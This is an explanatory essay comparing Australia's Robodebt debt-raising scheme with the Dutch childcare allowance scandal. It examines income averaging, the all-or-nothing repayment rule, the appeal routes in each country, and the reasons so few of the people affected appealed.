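# Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the limits of appeal against mass automated enforcement

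## The two schemes and the routes of appeal

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated debt-collection scheme that the Australian government ran against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) arose from the way the Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare allowances from parents, mostly between 2009 and 2019. In both cases, authorities imposed wrongful sanctions in bulk, meaning debts, stoppages or restrictions on people who did not owe or deserve them. From the start, anyone in either country who received a demand for repayment could ask the agency to review it and then appeal to an independent tribunal or court, yet the demands continued for years.

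### Robodebt

Centrelink, the arm of Australia's Department of Human Services that pays welfare benefits, calculates many of them from the earnings that recipients report each fortnight. Payments fall as earnings rise, so a person who reports too little receives too much. The department proposed to find such overpayments by matching its files against tax records going back to 2010–11. Ministers adopted the scheme in the May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts on the basis of this matching alone.

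The flaw was income averaging. The department spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned in each, which gives a false picture of anyone with irregular work. According to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government used this method to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Press figures are sometimes higher; The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports more than 440,000 people. The court's figure is safer because it rests on evidence from the litigation.

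The government conceded the legal point in stages. On 27 November 2019, in a test case brought by a welfare recipient named Amato, it consented to a declaration that her debt was invalid. In 2020 it began to cancel and refund the averaged debts. In June 2021, Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and declared more generally that a debt decision was not valid if the department had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of what the person earned in the fortnights concerned. The ruling was about proof, so it does not mean that Centrelink had paid all 433,000 people correctly, and the government argued in its defence that some had in fact been overpaid. But as Murphy stressed, the state must have a proper legal basis for a debt before it demands the money, and it had none for debts based solely on averaging.

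Robodebt was almost entirely automated. Before 2015, computers also matched welfare and tax data, but a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed Australia's main review tribunal, contrasted this practice with Robodebt in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Under Robodebt, the software compared the figures and sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or the department thought the answer insufficient, the software calculated a debt and sent a demand for it, usually without any officer having looked at the file. Recipients now had to do the checking that the department used to do, and might need payslips from several years back.

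### The Dutch childcare allowance

Since January 2005 the Netherlands has paid working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In 2019 about 656,000 parents received it, at a cost of more than three billion euros. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, the allowances branch of the tax authority, paid the money as an advance and fixed the final amount after the end of the year, based on the parents' income and actual childcare costs. Parents paid a share themselves, the "own contribution", which in 2019 averaged €1,800 out of costs of €6,500. These details come from *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a study by the Council of State (Raad van State) of its own part in the affair. The Council's judicial branch is the highest court for these cases.

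A system of advances depends on later settlement, but from 2005 to 2009 the agency mostly granted and paid allowances and did little settling. It began to check systematically whether parents had been entitled to the money only after 2009. By then, several years of advances could fall due together, and some families faced demands for many tens of thousands of euros. The demands were so large because of the all-or-nothing rule, under which the agency reclaimed a whole year's allowance if any part of the parent's own contribution was unproven. The highest court accepted that approach from 2011 until October 2019.

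About 69,000 people had registered as possible victims by the end of 2023, when registration closed. The Dutch authorities have recognised over 43,000 of them as harmed, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, a government statement of February 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with Australia's 433,000, which covers everyone against whom the government raised a certain type of debt, whether or not they complained. The Dutch figure covers only people who applied and whose claims officials accepted, so it misses any harmed parent who never registered.

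The Dutch scheme was less automated. Software scored applications for risk, which helped determine which parents were scrutinised, but staff took the decisions, often stopping or reclaiming the allowances of a whole group of parents at once. Raad van State reported that the agency's use of risk profiles, of checks that drew on recorded (dual) nationality and of a blacklist did not come to light in any of the appeals it heard, and that parents had not complained of these practices there. Parents who had not been told about the practices could hardly have complained of them. The main similarity between the two schemes was that an agency applied one bad rule to thousands of files without weighing the facts of each, though in the Netherlands officials did this largely by hand.

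### The ladder of review in Australia

An Australian appeal started from the debt letter, in which the department told recipients that they had rights of review. The first step was internal review, in which an officer of the department reconsidered the case and could confirm, change or cancel the debt. The department sent the outcome to the person concerned and did not publish it. Someone who found their old payslips could do well at this stage. Murphy described a whole category of people whose averaged debts the department later recalculated from payslips and bank statements. An officer could correct the sum in this way without considering whether averaging was lawful. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran internal reviews, told the Royal Commission she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were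 legally unenforceable.

The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which was independent of the department and was replaced by a new tribunal in 2024. It carried out merits review, which means it decided each case afresh instead of only checking whether the agency had acted lawfully. A tribunal member could therefore take new evidence, reach a different view of the facts and set the debt aside. Welfare cases went first to a division known as Tier 1, or AAT1. Hearings there were private, and the member questioned the applicant, who was the only party in the room. The member could require written submissions from the department but, as Kyrou explained, could not compel it to attend. The tribunal did not publish AAT1 decisions.

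Either side could appeal an AAT1 decision to the second tier, AAT2, for another full merits review of the original debt. Both parties had to appear and argue against each other, and the tribunal usually published its decision, so AAT2 was the first level at which an outsider could learn what the tribunal thought of averaging. But a case reached AAT2 only if one of the parties appealed. A recipient who had won at AAT1 had no reason to appeal, and the department had one only if it wanted a contested, public ruling.

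The Federal Court hears appeals from the AAT on questions of law, leaves the facts to the tribunal, and publishes its judgments. Unlike an AAT decision, its interpretation of a statute binds the tribunal and the department in every later case. Murphy observed that if the department had disagreed with the tribunal members who rejected averaging, it could have appealed to a court and had the question finally decided. The class action that he dealt with was also in the Federal Court. A few welfare recipients brought it in November 2019 on behalf of a very large group, claiming restitution and damages, and a claim of that kind does not have to go through internal review and the tribunal first.

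### The ladder of review in the Netherlands

Dutch parents also began with internal review, by lodging an objection (*bezwaar*) with the allowances agency. The agency reconsidered its decision and could withdraw it, amend it or let it stand. It sent its answer only to the parent. Dutch law treats an unchallenged decision as lawful, even in the civil courts, so a parent who missed this step could also lose the chance to dispute the decision there.

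The parent could then appeal to the administrative judges of a district court (*rechtbank*), whose task was narrower than that of an Australian tribunal member. The judges tested whether the agency's decision was lawful when the agency made it. In principle they ignored later events, and they considered only the parts of the decision that the parent had contested. They could annul an unlawful decision in whole or in part. They could also make their own inquiries to supplement the facts, but the Raad van State concluded that administrative judges should have been more critical of the agency's information and more willing to help the weaker party. District courts publish a selection of their judgments.

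The last step was an appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division (*Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak*) of the Council of State. Formally, its judges review the district court's ruling, again for lawfulness. In practice, they also had to settle what the legislation meant, because it did not specify what should happen to a parent who had met only some of the conditions. The agency and the lower courts follow the Division's published rulings.

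Appealing was harder than the list of steps suggests. For each year, the agency made separate decisions on a family's advance, entitlement, any revision of that entitlement, repayment and other matters, and the parent had to contest each decision separately or lose the right to do so. The administrative judges had no say over enforced collection, which the civil courts handled, so they saw little of how their rulings affected households. The process was also long. The agency issued demands for the years 2005 to 2009 until 2014, and the Division was still deciding disputes over those years in 2016.

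On paper, Australian recipients had the better remedy at the second step of appeal, where they could get a fresh decision on all the evidence. Dutch parents had better publicity at the highest level of appeal. These advantages did not stop either scheme.

### Three ways in which appeals can fail

In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks and balances should have ended Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. Failures of this kind have several possible explanations, including the common one that the appeal system was overwhelmed. It helps to distinguish these explanations because they leave different evidence and call for different solutions.

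When an appeal system receives more cases than its reviewers can handle, a backlog of undecided cases grows, and more reviewers or faster procedures will help. The Dutch redress programme has had this problem. In February 2026 about 7,400 parents still had an objection pending against the assessment of their compensation. Such a backlog is much harder to find at the highest level of appeal in the Netherlands while the scandal was under way. Between 2008 and 2020 the Division received 1,875 appeals about childcare allowance, little more than 1% of the 160,821 cases it received in total. Even in 2012, after a sharp rise, it received only 209 childcare appeals.

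Those figures fit better with a second kind of failure, in which too few of the people wronged ever appeal. The relevant measure is then the appeal rate, the share of people under a decision who challenge it. The 1,875 appeals come to about one for every 23 of the 43,000 parents whom the authorities later recognised as harmed. The number of harmed parents who appealed was probably smaller still, since one family could have several appeals running and some of those who appealed will not have been victims. These appeals are only the final stage, and more people will have objected or gone to a district court. Still, the judges at that stage could learn very little from the small number of appeals about how many parents were in trouble, and even with time to spare they could not correct decisions that nobody brought to them.

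Even when people appeal and win promptly, the agency may carry on as before with everyone else. Such rulings lack general effect, the power of one ruling to change how the agency treats everyone in the same position. This was the typical failure in Australia. AAT members repeatedly rejected averaging, and Beach recorded that the government maintained the scheme despite their decisions and despite legal advice that it was unlawful. Doubling the number of tribunal members would have produced more decisions, but the department would still have applied each one only to the person who had won.

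One of these failures can hide another. If even one in ten of the people with an averaged debt had gone to AAT1, it would have received about 43,000 cases, and a tribunal that had seemed adequate might have proved far too small. A separate problem is that a reviewer can hear a case and decide it wrongly. This was a large part of the Dutch scandal, because from 2011 to 2019 the Division's rulings had full general effect but upheld the agency's rule.

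The distinction matters for a guardian AI, a hypothetical and very capable AI with a limited mandate to prevent certain harms everywhere, by force if needed. Designers who prepared only for a very large number of appeals would guard against only one of these failures. The AI's rules could still be unsound if few people complained, or if complaints regularly succeeded.

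## How wrong debts were produced in bulk

Australian officials began matching welfare files against tax records in 1991. Each year they found roughly 300,000 discrepancies between the income recipients had declared and what their employers had reported. The department investigated only the riskiest, about 20,000 a year, because checking the rest by hand cost too much. These figures come from *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies.

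Under this older procedure, a compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips. If none came, the officer used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the earnings fortnight by fortnight to see whether Centrelink had paid too much. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after an officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures. Years before the department automated averaging, the guidelines also warned that the result could be wrong if a person's income varied greatly or a job lasted only part of the year. The department told Glenn that it had averaged incomes since the early 1980s. This is true but misleading, because the Royal Commission found, according to the Australian law journal LSJ, that officials had used averaging "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information.

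Robodebt pursued the discrepancies that officers had left alone. The first version covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later added five more years. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), points to two mistakes in this plan. A discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, and the files that officers had already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. As the department worked down its list, it could expect to reach more people who owed little or nothing.

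### From tax record to debt notice

A tax record shows how much an employer paid someone in a year and the start and end dates the employer reported for the job. Welfare entitlement depends on what the person earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from the yearly total, and the dates are often imprecise. Glenn pointed out that a student who works for two weeks in every holiday may appear in the record as employed continuously from their first day of work to their last.

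One of his cases, a Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit, telling Centrelink she no longer worked there. The tax record showed her in the job for the full financial year. The software spread her pay over the whole year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53, which the department eventually reduced to zero.

The letter about a discrepancy went to the person's online government account or last known address and gave them 21 days to log in and "confirm" their income. If they didn't answer that letter or a reminder, the software averaged the income in their tax record. Confirming the yearly total could also lead to averaging. Mr S, a casual security guard in another of Glenn's cases, confirmed his total because it was correct. He had not entered a figure for each fortnight, so the software averaged his pay and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43, which was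 also later reduced to zero. The software also used averages to fill the gaps when someone accounted for only part of their income, and it could replace an answer outside set tolerances with an average if the person did not then verify it.

The department had good reason to expect averaging to be the normal outcome. In its 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people responded to the first letter and half of those accepted the tax figures, so only about one person in five offered anything that might have replaced those figures. The Royal Commission called the pilot's results alarming. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's conclusion that the department should have expected 60% of its planned reviews to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

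People who wanted to contest the figures needed old payslips or bank statements. Centrelink's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews reached back five years or more. Some employers had closed, and others no longer had the records or would not help. The department still had the power to demand payroll data, but to save money it had stopped doing so. When Ms H asked whether Centrelink could contact her former employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility.

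For each fortnight in which the averaged income exceeded the permitted amount, the software treated part of the benefit as overpaid. It then added a 10% "recovery fee" if the person had not replied, or had answered "no" when asked whether personal factors had affected their reporting. By law, the fee was a penalty only for people who had withheld information or misreported their income without a reasonable excuse. The software charged it without any finding on either the reporting or the excuse.

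The department recovered the money from current recipients by withholding part of their benefit. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. The Royal Commission found that computers generated the vast majority of garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money. In *Debt by design*, a study of the scheme, the Australian social policy scholar Whiteford (2021) reports that Amato, who later brought the test case, learned of her debt only when a tax refund of about A$1,700 went towards it.

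### A worked example of averaging

This example simplifies the benefit rules. Someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year and draws no benefit. They then lose the job, draw benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly report that they have no earnings in that time. The rules exempt the first A$100 of earnings in a fortnight and cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

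| | Fortnights 1–13: in work, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit, no work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | none, as no benefit was due | A$0 |
| Cut based on averaged earnings | none, as no benefit was due | A$200 |

The year's earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 over the 26 fortnights. In the second half of the year, the person therefore seems to have earned A$400 more than the exempt amount every fortnight, and to have received A$200 too much each time. Centrelink had paid this person the correct amount, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × 0.5 × 400 = A$2,600, which the 10% fee raises to A$2,860.

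Amato's year was much like this. She worked full time for the first six months, then stopped to study on a student benefit. Her debt came to just over A$3,200. After she went to court, the department obtained her pay records from her employers and cut the debt to A$1.48.

Averaging left some people better off, as Glenn observed. Suppose the person in the example had drawn benefit all year and declared the A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights. The correct cut would be 13 × 450 = A$5,850, while the averaged figures would give 26 × 200 = A$5,200, which is A$650 too little. The large false debts arise when averaging moves earnings from a time when the person had no benefit to lose into a time when they did.

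That can happen even to someone who never leaves the welfare system. Whiteford explains that recipients whose earnings reduce their payment to nothing can stay enrolled for up to six fortnights, so that they need not reapply when the work ends. For example, a casual worker on a fortnightly benefit of A$500 might earn A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The correct cut is A$500, the whole of the first payment. Averaging gives earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight and a cut of A$450 both times, so the worker appears to owe an extra A$400. For decades, Australian governments had encouraged recipients to take this sort of irregular work.

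### The volume of notices and the checks that went

The department increased the number of cases in stages. From July 2015 its staff worked through 100,000 cases by hand under the new approach, no longer asking employers for records. In July 2016 it put about 1,000 cases into the online system. From September it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously investigated in a year.

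The department expected about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old annual figure. This was a forecast, though writers often quote it as a count. A firmer measure of scale is Whiteford's figure of nearly 687,000 reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019. That is more than the 433,000 people with averaged debts because some debts did not rely on averaging and one person could have several.

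The department already collected debts in bulk. In 2016 it sent debt notices to about 1.57 million people, and the online system accounted for only 8% of them. Robodebt differed in how little evidence supported each notice. The software sometimes failed to match the employer a person had declared, such as "Maccas", with McDonald's, and counted the same wages twice. An officer who looked at the file could see that the two names meant the same employer and that the income was already on record. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist about this fault and several others, including the counting of exempt income. The worker also said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or the employer had supplied earlier. The claims were described as incorrect in a media statement, but the department introduced a manual check, which the Royal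 Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the complaints were valid.

### How many of the Australian debts were wrong

While the scheme was running, the department never tried to find out how many debts were likely to be too high. When Glenn asked whether it had modelled this, it said it had not.

Early press reports gave an error rate of 20%. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) put this at around 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. Glenn rightly rejected this reading. The 20% were people who received the first letter, explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the debts were wrong.

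Glenn was partly reassured that the share of people cleared was about the same as under the old manual system, where it had ranged from 17% to 25.5%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, under the old system, officers had made inquiries in the cases that were not cleared, often including a request to the employer, whereas most such cases under Robodebt rested on averages. Glenn also noted that the online system dealt with lower-risk files, which may have included more discrepancies that were not debts. If so, the share of people cleared should have risen. It stayed near 20%, which suggests that some people who would once have been cleared were now receiving debts.

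A better estimate starts from how often the department used averaging. By its own count on 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Whiteford reports that nearly 70% of debts across the whole scheme involved full or partial averaging.

Averaging would rarely have given the right fortnightly figure for recipients who had any income. For the Royal Commission, Whiteford examined government data on people who received the main working-age and student payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19, and he published a summary on Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of the people whose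 income varied, more than 80% had fortnights in which it differed from their own average by over A$200.

If the people with averaged debts were like other recipients, averaging misstated the income of at least nine in ten of them. Combined with the 70%, this implies that roughly two-thirds of all the debts rested on wrong income figures. The estimate is rough because some debts involved averaging for only a few fortnights. It also includes the debts of some people who had under-reported their earnings and did owe something. Nobody has established how many owed nothing.

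Individual cases show how large the errors could be. Glenn described six people whose debts totalled A$20,597 and fell by 92%, to A$1,717, after reassessment. People who complain to an ombudsman probably have worse errors than most, so the average debt may not have been as inflated. Judging whether the debts were lawful requires no sampling, because under the declaration Murphy made in 2021, every debt based on averaging alone was invalid, whatever the person had earned.

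### How the Dutch agency selected and stopped allowances

Wrongful sanctions in the Netherlands came from a combination of software that picked out files, fraud investigations that dealt with parents in groups, and a rule that turned small defects into very large debts.

The software was a risk-classification model that scored each application's likelihood of error by comparing it with earlier applications that staff had found to be right or wrong. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications, so the model affected who had to prove their case. Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch lower house inquiry, found that flaws in risk-based checks on benefits and allowances had exposed certain groups to suspicion more often than others, in breach of their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

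Such a bias is more serious when the rule that follows is harsh. Suppose a model sends twice as many files from one group for checking as from another, and a parent with any gap in the paperwork loses the whole allowance. The first group will lose about twice as many allowances, even if its members keep their records equally well.

Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. A team known as CAF (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*) investigated childminding agencies and other intermediaries that officials suspected of helping parents make false claims. When the team suspected an agency, officials could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it without first assessing whether any particular parent had done anything wrong. Evidence against an agency may justify a closer look at its customers, but it cannot show which of them, if any, took part in a fraud.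 Honest parents lost their allowances along with any dishonest ones, and then had to produce contracts, invoices and proof of payment to get the money back.

### The all-or-nothing rule in figures

Once the agency asked for proof, the all-or-nothing rule determined how much parents would lose if any of it was missing. In another simplified example, a family's childcare costs €10,000 in a year. The allowance covers 80%, or €8,000, and the parents must pay the other €2,000. They can prove all but €300 of their payments.

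Under a proportional rule, the parents would have kept an allowance of 80% of the accepted €9,700 in costs, or €7,760, and repaid €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the full €8,000, more than 33 times as much. If the missing amount had been €10 instead of €300, they would have owed €8 under the proportional rule but still €8,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. When the same gap appeared three years running, perhaps because the parents paid part of the bill in cash and kept no receipts, the debt came to €24,000.

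Australia's income averaging got people's earnings wrong, so someone who found their payslips could get the debt cancelled. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule could create a debt even when the facts were accurate. A parent who handed over every document she had and admitted that one payment was missing gave the authorities grounds to reclaim the whole allowance.

The inquiry by the Tweede Kamer described how the burdens on claimants reinforced one another. The law made people responsible for the accuracy of the information behind their benefits and allowances, in a system where mistakes were easy to make. A mistake could lead to a large repayment demand and a heavy fine, and officials no longer distinguished between errors and deliberate fraud. The inquiry also found that the money agencies expected to recover from wrongly paid benefits encouraged them to look for more fraud, even where there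 was none. Australian ministers had likewise counted on savings from Robodebt before anyone had established that the debts existed.

The available numbers are not enough to calculate an error rate for the Dutch decisions. The 43,000 recognised victims are people whose claims for redress succeeded, but an error rate would have to be a share of all reclaims and stoppages. It would also depend on what counts as wrong. A reclaim of €8,000 over a missing €300 was lawful as long as the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, but 97% of it was excessive under the proportional rule.

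### The burden of proof

In both countries the agency moved the burden of proof onto the people it said owed money. There is a case for some of this, because people know more about their own jobs and childcare bills than the state does, and asking them is cheaper than investigating. Glenn considered it entirely reasonable for the department to ask people to explain a discrepancy. An agency that pays allowances in advance also has to ask for receipts at some point.

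Under the older Australian procedure, if a payslip was missing, the officer contacted the employer. Under Robodebt, if the person did not supply the missing information, the system raised a debt, even though, as Whiteford points out, the law required the government to prove that a debt existed. Whether people received a wrongful debt then depended less on what they had earned than on whether the letter reached them, whether they understood it and whether they could still find their records. A process that treats a failure to reply as an admission will make most of its mistakes with disadvantaged people. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ that many of them will always be unable to disprove a claim by the government.

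### Errors with a common cause

Officials make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a date or overlooking a payslip, largely independently of one another. If officers working separately get one file in twenty wrong, about 5,000 of 100,000 files will be wrong, and the number will barely change from year to year. Now suppose that a single rule decides all 100,000 files, with a one in twenty chance that the rule is unsound in every case. The expected number of errors is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

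Robodebt's income-averaging rule worked for the few recipients with steady incomes, but nearly all its errors had the same cause. The Dutch tax agency likewise applied its all-or-nothing rule in file after file, and when it stopped the allowances of a childcare agency's customers as a group, one doubtful inference affected every family.

A shared cause also weakens any check that relies on the same rule or the same data. Ms D, another person in Glenn's report, asked online for a reassessment of her A$2,203 debt because she suspected the system had averaged her income. She said she learned by text at 2 a.m. the next day that the original decision stood. The debt fell to A$332 only after a staff member recalculated it from her payslips. Even a human check could fail if it started from the same record. The officer who first reassessed Ms H's debt decided that she had worked for her old employer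 all year, which was the error she had reported.

However, a fault shared by many decisions needs to be found only once. Anyone who read a single averaged file carefully could have seen what was wrong with hundreds of thousands of others. In 2020 the Australian government was able to cancel or refund the averaged debts as a class, without first working out what each person had earned. The Dutch authorities could not undo their decisions so simply, because staff had made them over many years and for differing reasons, and some of the parents really had been paid too much.

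## Why few people appealed

According to the Federal Court's figures, 88% of Australians with an averaged debt paid at least part of it, and probably fewer than 2% appealed to the tribunal.

### How many Australians asked for review

The share of people who asked for internal review is unknown. The Administrative Review Council, which monitors Australian administrative law, says in its issues paper *Social security inquiry* (2025) that Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, publishes no figures on the number, results or duration of its internal reviews. A count would also miss some people who tried to get a review. The Council cites evidence that staff refused some applicants a formal review or steered them into a less formal reassessment.

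In the department's 2015 pilot, about one person in five replied to the first letter without agreeing with it. These people were the most willing to argue, so the share who later asked for a formal review was probably well below a fifth. This is a guess, because some people who ignored the first letter will have objected once they saw a debt.

The tribunal's figures are a little better. Kyrou reports that AAT1 questioned averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. That is about 545 decisions, or about one for every 800 people with an averaged debt (0.13%). This is a minimum, because an applicant with a full set of payslips could have the debt corrected without anyone discussing averaging.

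The Guardian's *Outcome of debt decision appeals* supports a higher estimate. It charts the tribunal's monthly decisions on Centrelink debts from March 2016 to March 2017, on a scale that stops at 200. If the tribunal had decided 200 such appeals every month from September 2016, when the department began its mass mailing, to November 2019, the total would be 7,800, or 1.8% of the 433,000. This estimate is generous because many of those appeals would have concerned other kinds of debt, but monthly numbers may have risen after March 2017.

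Appellants were a small minority of the people affected, even on a deliberately extreme assumption. AAT1 received 13,013 social security cases of every kind in 2020–21, the busiest of four recent years for which the Administrative Review Council gives figures. Four years at that rate would produce about 52,000 cases. Even if all of them had been about averaged debts, they would equal only 12% of the number of people affected.

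More people dropped out before the second tier. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, AAT2 received 13 to 18 applications about welfare payments for every 100 that AAT1 received. If people with averaged debts behaved the same way, between one and 18 of every 1,000 reached AAT1, and at most three reached AAT2, the first level that usually published its decisions.

### How many Dutch parents appealed

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division received 1,875 childcare appeals, equal to 4.4% of the number of parents recognised as harmed and 2.7% of the number who registered. These percentages are upper limits on the share of parents who reached the last step of appeal. The shares who objected or went to a district court were presumably higher, but calculating them would require the agency's count of objections, the courts' count of childcare cases and the number of parents who faced a reclaim or a stoppage.

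Dutch parents may therefore have been more persistent than Australian welfare recipients, even though the Dutch figure is for the last step of appeal and the Australian one is for the first independent step. They had more money at stake, since an averaged Australian debt came to about A$4,100 per person, while some Dutch families owed many tens of thousands of euros.

### Letters and telephone calls

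Some Australians never knew they had a debt to dispute. Schneider explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that they had stopped receiving benefits, moved house or had no reason to check their online government account. Schneider leads law reform work at Economic Justice Australia, which represents welfare-rights legal services.

People who did receive a letter often could not tell why they owed money or how the department had calculated the amount. For some periods, the letters gave no telephone number. The debt notice mentioned the right of review, but this was of limited use to people who couldn't see what there was to correct. An advocate told the Senate Community Affairs Committee about a man on a disability pension who earned a modest wage pushing supermarket trolleys. He received a debt notice for A$14,500 and did not understand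 the letters (*Robodebt*, 2022).

Calling or visiting Centrelink did not reliably help. The department hired short-term staff to handle the large number of enquiries, but according to Schneider they lacked the necessary knowledge. Witnesses told the Senate committee that staff could not explain the debts, said information was not on file, or contradicted what colleagues had said.

Almost all of this evidence is testimony from people who came forward or from the advocates who helped them. The accounts agree with one another and establish that the obstacles were real, but they don't show what proportion of recipients met each one. The pilot's figure of 60% who did not reply is firmer, though some of them will have understood the letter and ignored it.

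### Old pay records and incomplete files

People who wanted to challenge a debt then needed proof. The Royal Commission heard that Centrelink refused to review some debts unless the person supplied bank statements or payslips. Many people had an averaged debt because they lacked such records, and so they could not get the debt reviewed either. In 2016 Parliament removed a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover welfare debts, which made old debts easier to pursue. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit, and saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

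Finding the records did not always help either. A shift worker in residential youth care, who had three rates of pay and was often called in at the last minute, told the Senate committee that Centrelink had instructed her to guess her earnings. She did, received a large debt and sent in some payslips, which made no difference. Advocates found that they often needed a freedom of information request to get the details of a debt, work out where it came from and test whether it was valid. A recipient without an advocate would have had to know that they could make such a request.

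Dutch parents had a similar difficulty. The agency kept its risk profiles and blacklist hidden, so a parent might spend months arguing over a missing receipt without learning why the agency had picked out her file.

Parents also had to meet deadlines. Dutch administrative law generally allows six weeks to object, after which the decision stands. The allowances agency issued several decisions for each year. Suppose a family faced nine decisions over three years and had a 90% chance of answering each one in time. If the chances are independent, the probability of meeting all nine deadlines is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so a fairly well-organised family would probably lose the right to contest at least one decision.

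### Recovery during a dispute

An appeal did not reliably stop the department from collecting. In the clearest Australian example, a woman with an acquired brain injury had a case before the AAT. Centrelink was supposed to pause recovery and had noted this on her record, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Her advocate asked about them and was told at first that they were probably a scam. After two more calls, Centrelink admitted that its computer was making them and that staff could not override it. Staff could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay.

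How often this happened is unknown, but the Royal Commission recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovery while a debt is in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it. This matters because an appeal can take months. No statute sets a deadline for internal review, though Services Australia currently aims to finish at least 70% of formal reviews within 49 days. The median AAT1 case then took another nine weeks in 2020–21 and 15 weeks by 2023–24. After a 49-day review and a nine-week tribunal case, someone losing A$100 of benefit a fortnight would be A$800 poorer. People living on welfare payments may not be able to wait that long for a refund.

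In the Netherlands, an objection does not ordinarily suspend the decision it challenges, so a parent whose allowance had stopped had to find another way to pay for childcare or go without. The agency also refused personal payment plans to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Spread over five years, the €24,000 debt in the earlier example would cost €400 a month. A parent who could not get such terms might have to deal with seizures and arrears while trying to prepare an appeal. Because of the label, she also had to contest whether she was to blame, as well as the debt itself.

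### Legal help

A lawyer or an experienced advocate could help appellants avoid some of these problems, but few appellants had one. Social Security Rights Victoria, a legal centre whose evidence the Administrative Review Council cites, reported that welfare applicants were the least likely of all applicants at the AAT to have a lawyer. The Senate committee heard that vulnerable people depended heavily on community organisations because the department gave them so little support. The Royal Commission later asked the government to take the work of legal aid commissions and community legal centres during Robodebt into account when it next reviewed their funding.

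None of this shows how many people a legal centre turned away or how long they waited, which would be the useful figures. The tribunal's records count only lodged cases, so they omit people who gave up while on a waiting list.

In the Netherlands, a working group of the district courts concluded in 2021 that parents had lacked legal help when they objected and when they disputed repayment arrangements. The rules for subsidised legal aid contributed to this, because officials assess an application partly on whether the person could manage alone or with help from someone outside the legal aid system. Parents could harm their case when filling in an objection form, even though it looks like something most people can do. If they left out one of the agency's decisions, or conceded a missing payment without realising the consequences, a lawyer who joined the case later might be unable to repair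 the damage.

### Fear and exhaustion

*Accountability and justice*, a parliamentary report calling for the Royal Commission, notes that the department often left collection to private agencies. Schneider writes that these agencies had an incentive to mention all the enforcement measures Centrelink could use. Some recipients felt so pressured that they borrowed money or drew on their retirement savings early. In a submission to the Senate committee, one person described feeling "dejected, beaten, stomped on" and paying the full amount just to be finished with it.

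Some people also had a reason not to appeal, because averaging had made their debt too small and accurate payslips could have increased it. Most people could not have known whether their payslips would raise or lower the debt without doing the calculation themselves. In the Netherlands, a mistake could bring a heavy fine as well as a repayment demand, so parents with patchy records had reason to fear a closer look.

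### Who gave up

Researchers call the effort of dealing with the state "administrative burden" and usually divide it into three kinds. A debt notice without an explanation imposed learning costs, the work of finding out what the rules are and what one can do. A demand for five-year-old payslips imposed compliance costs, which are the forms, records, travel and waiting. Calls from a collector during an appeal imposed psychological costs, which include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control.

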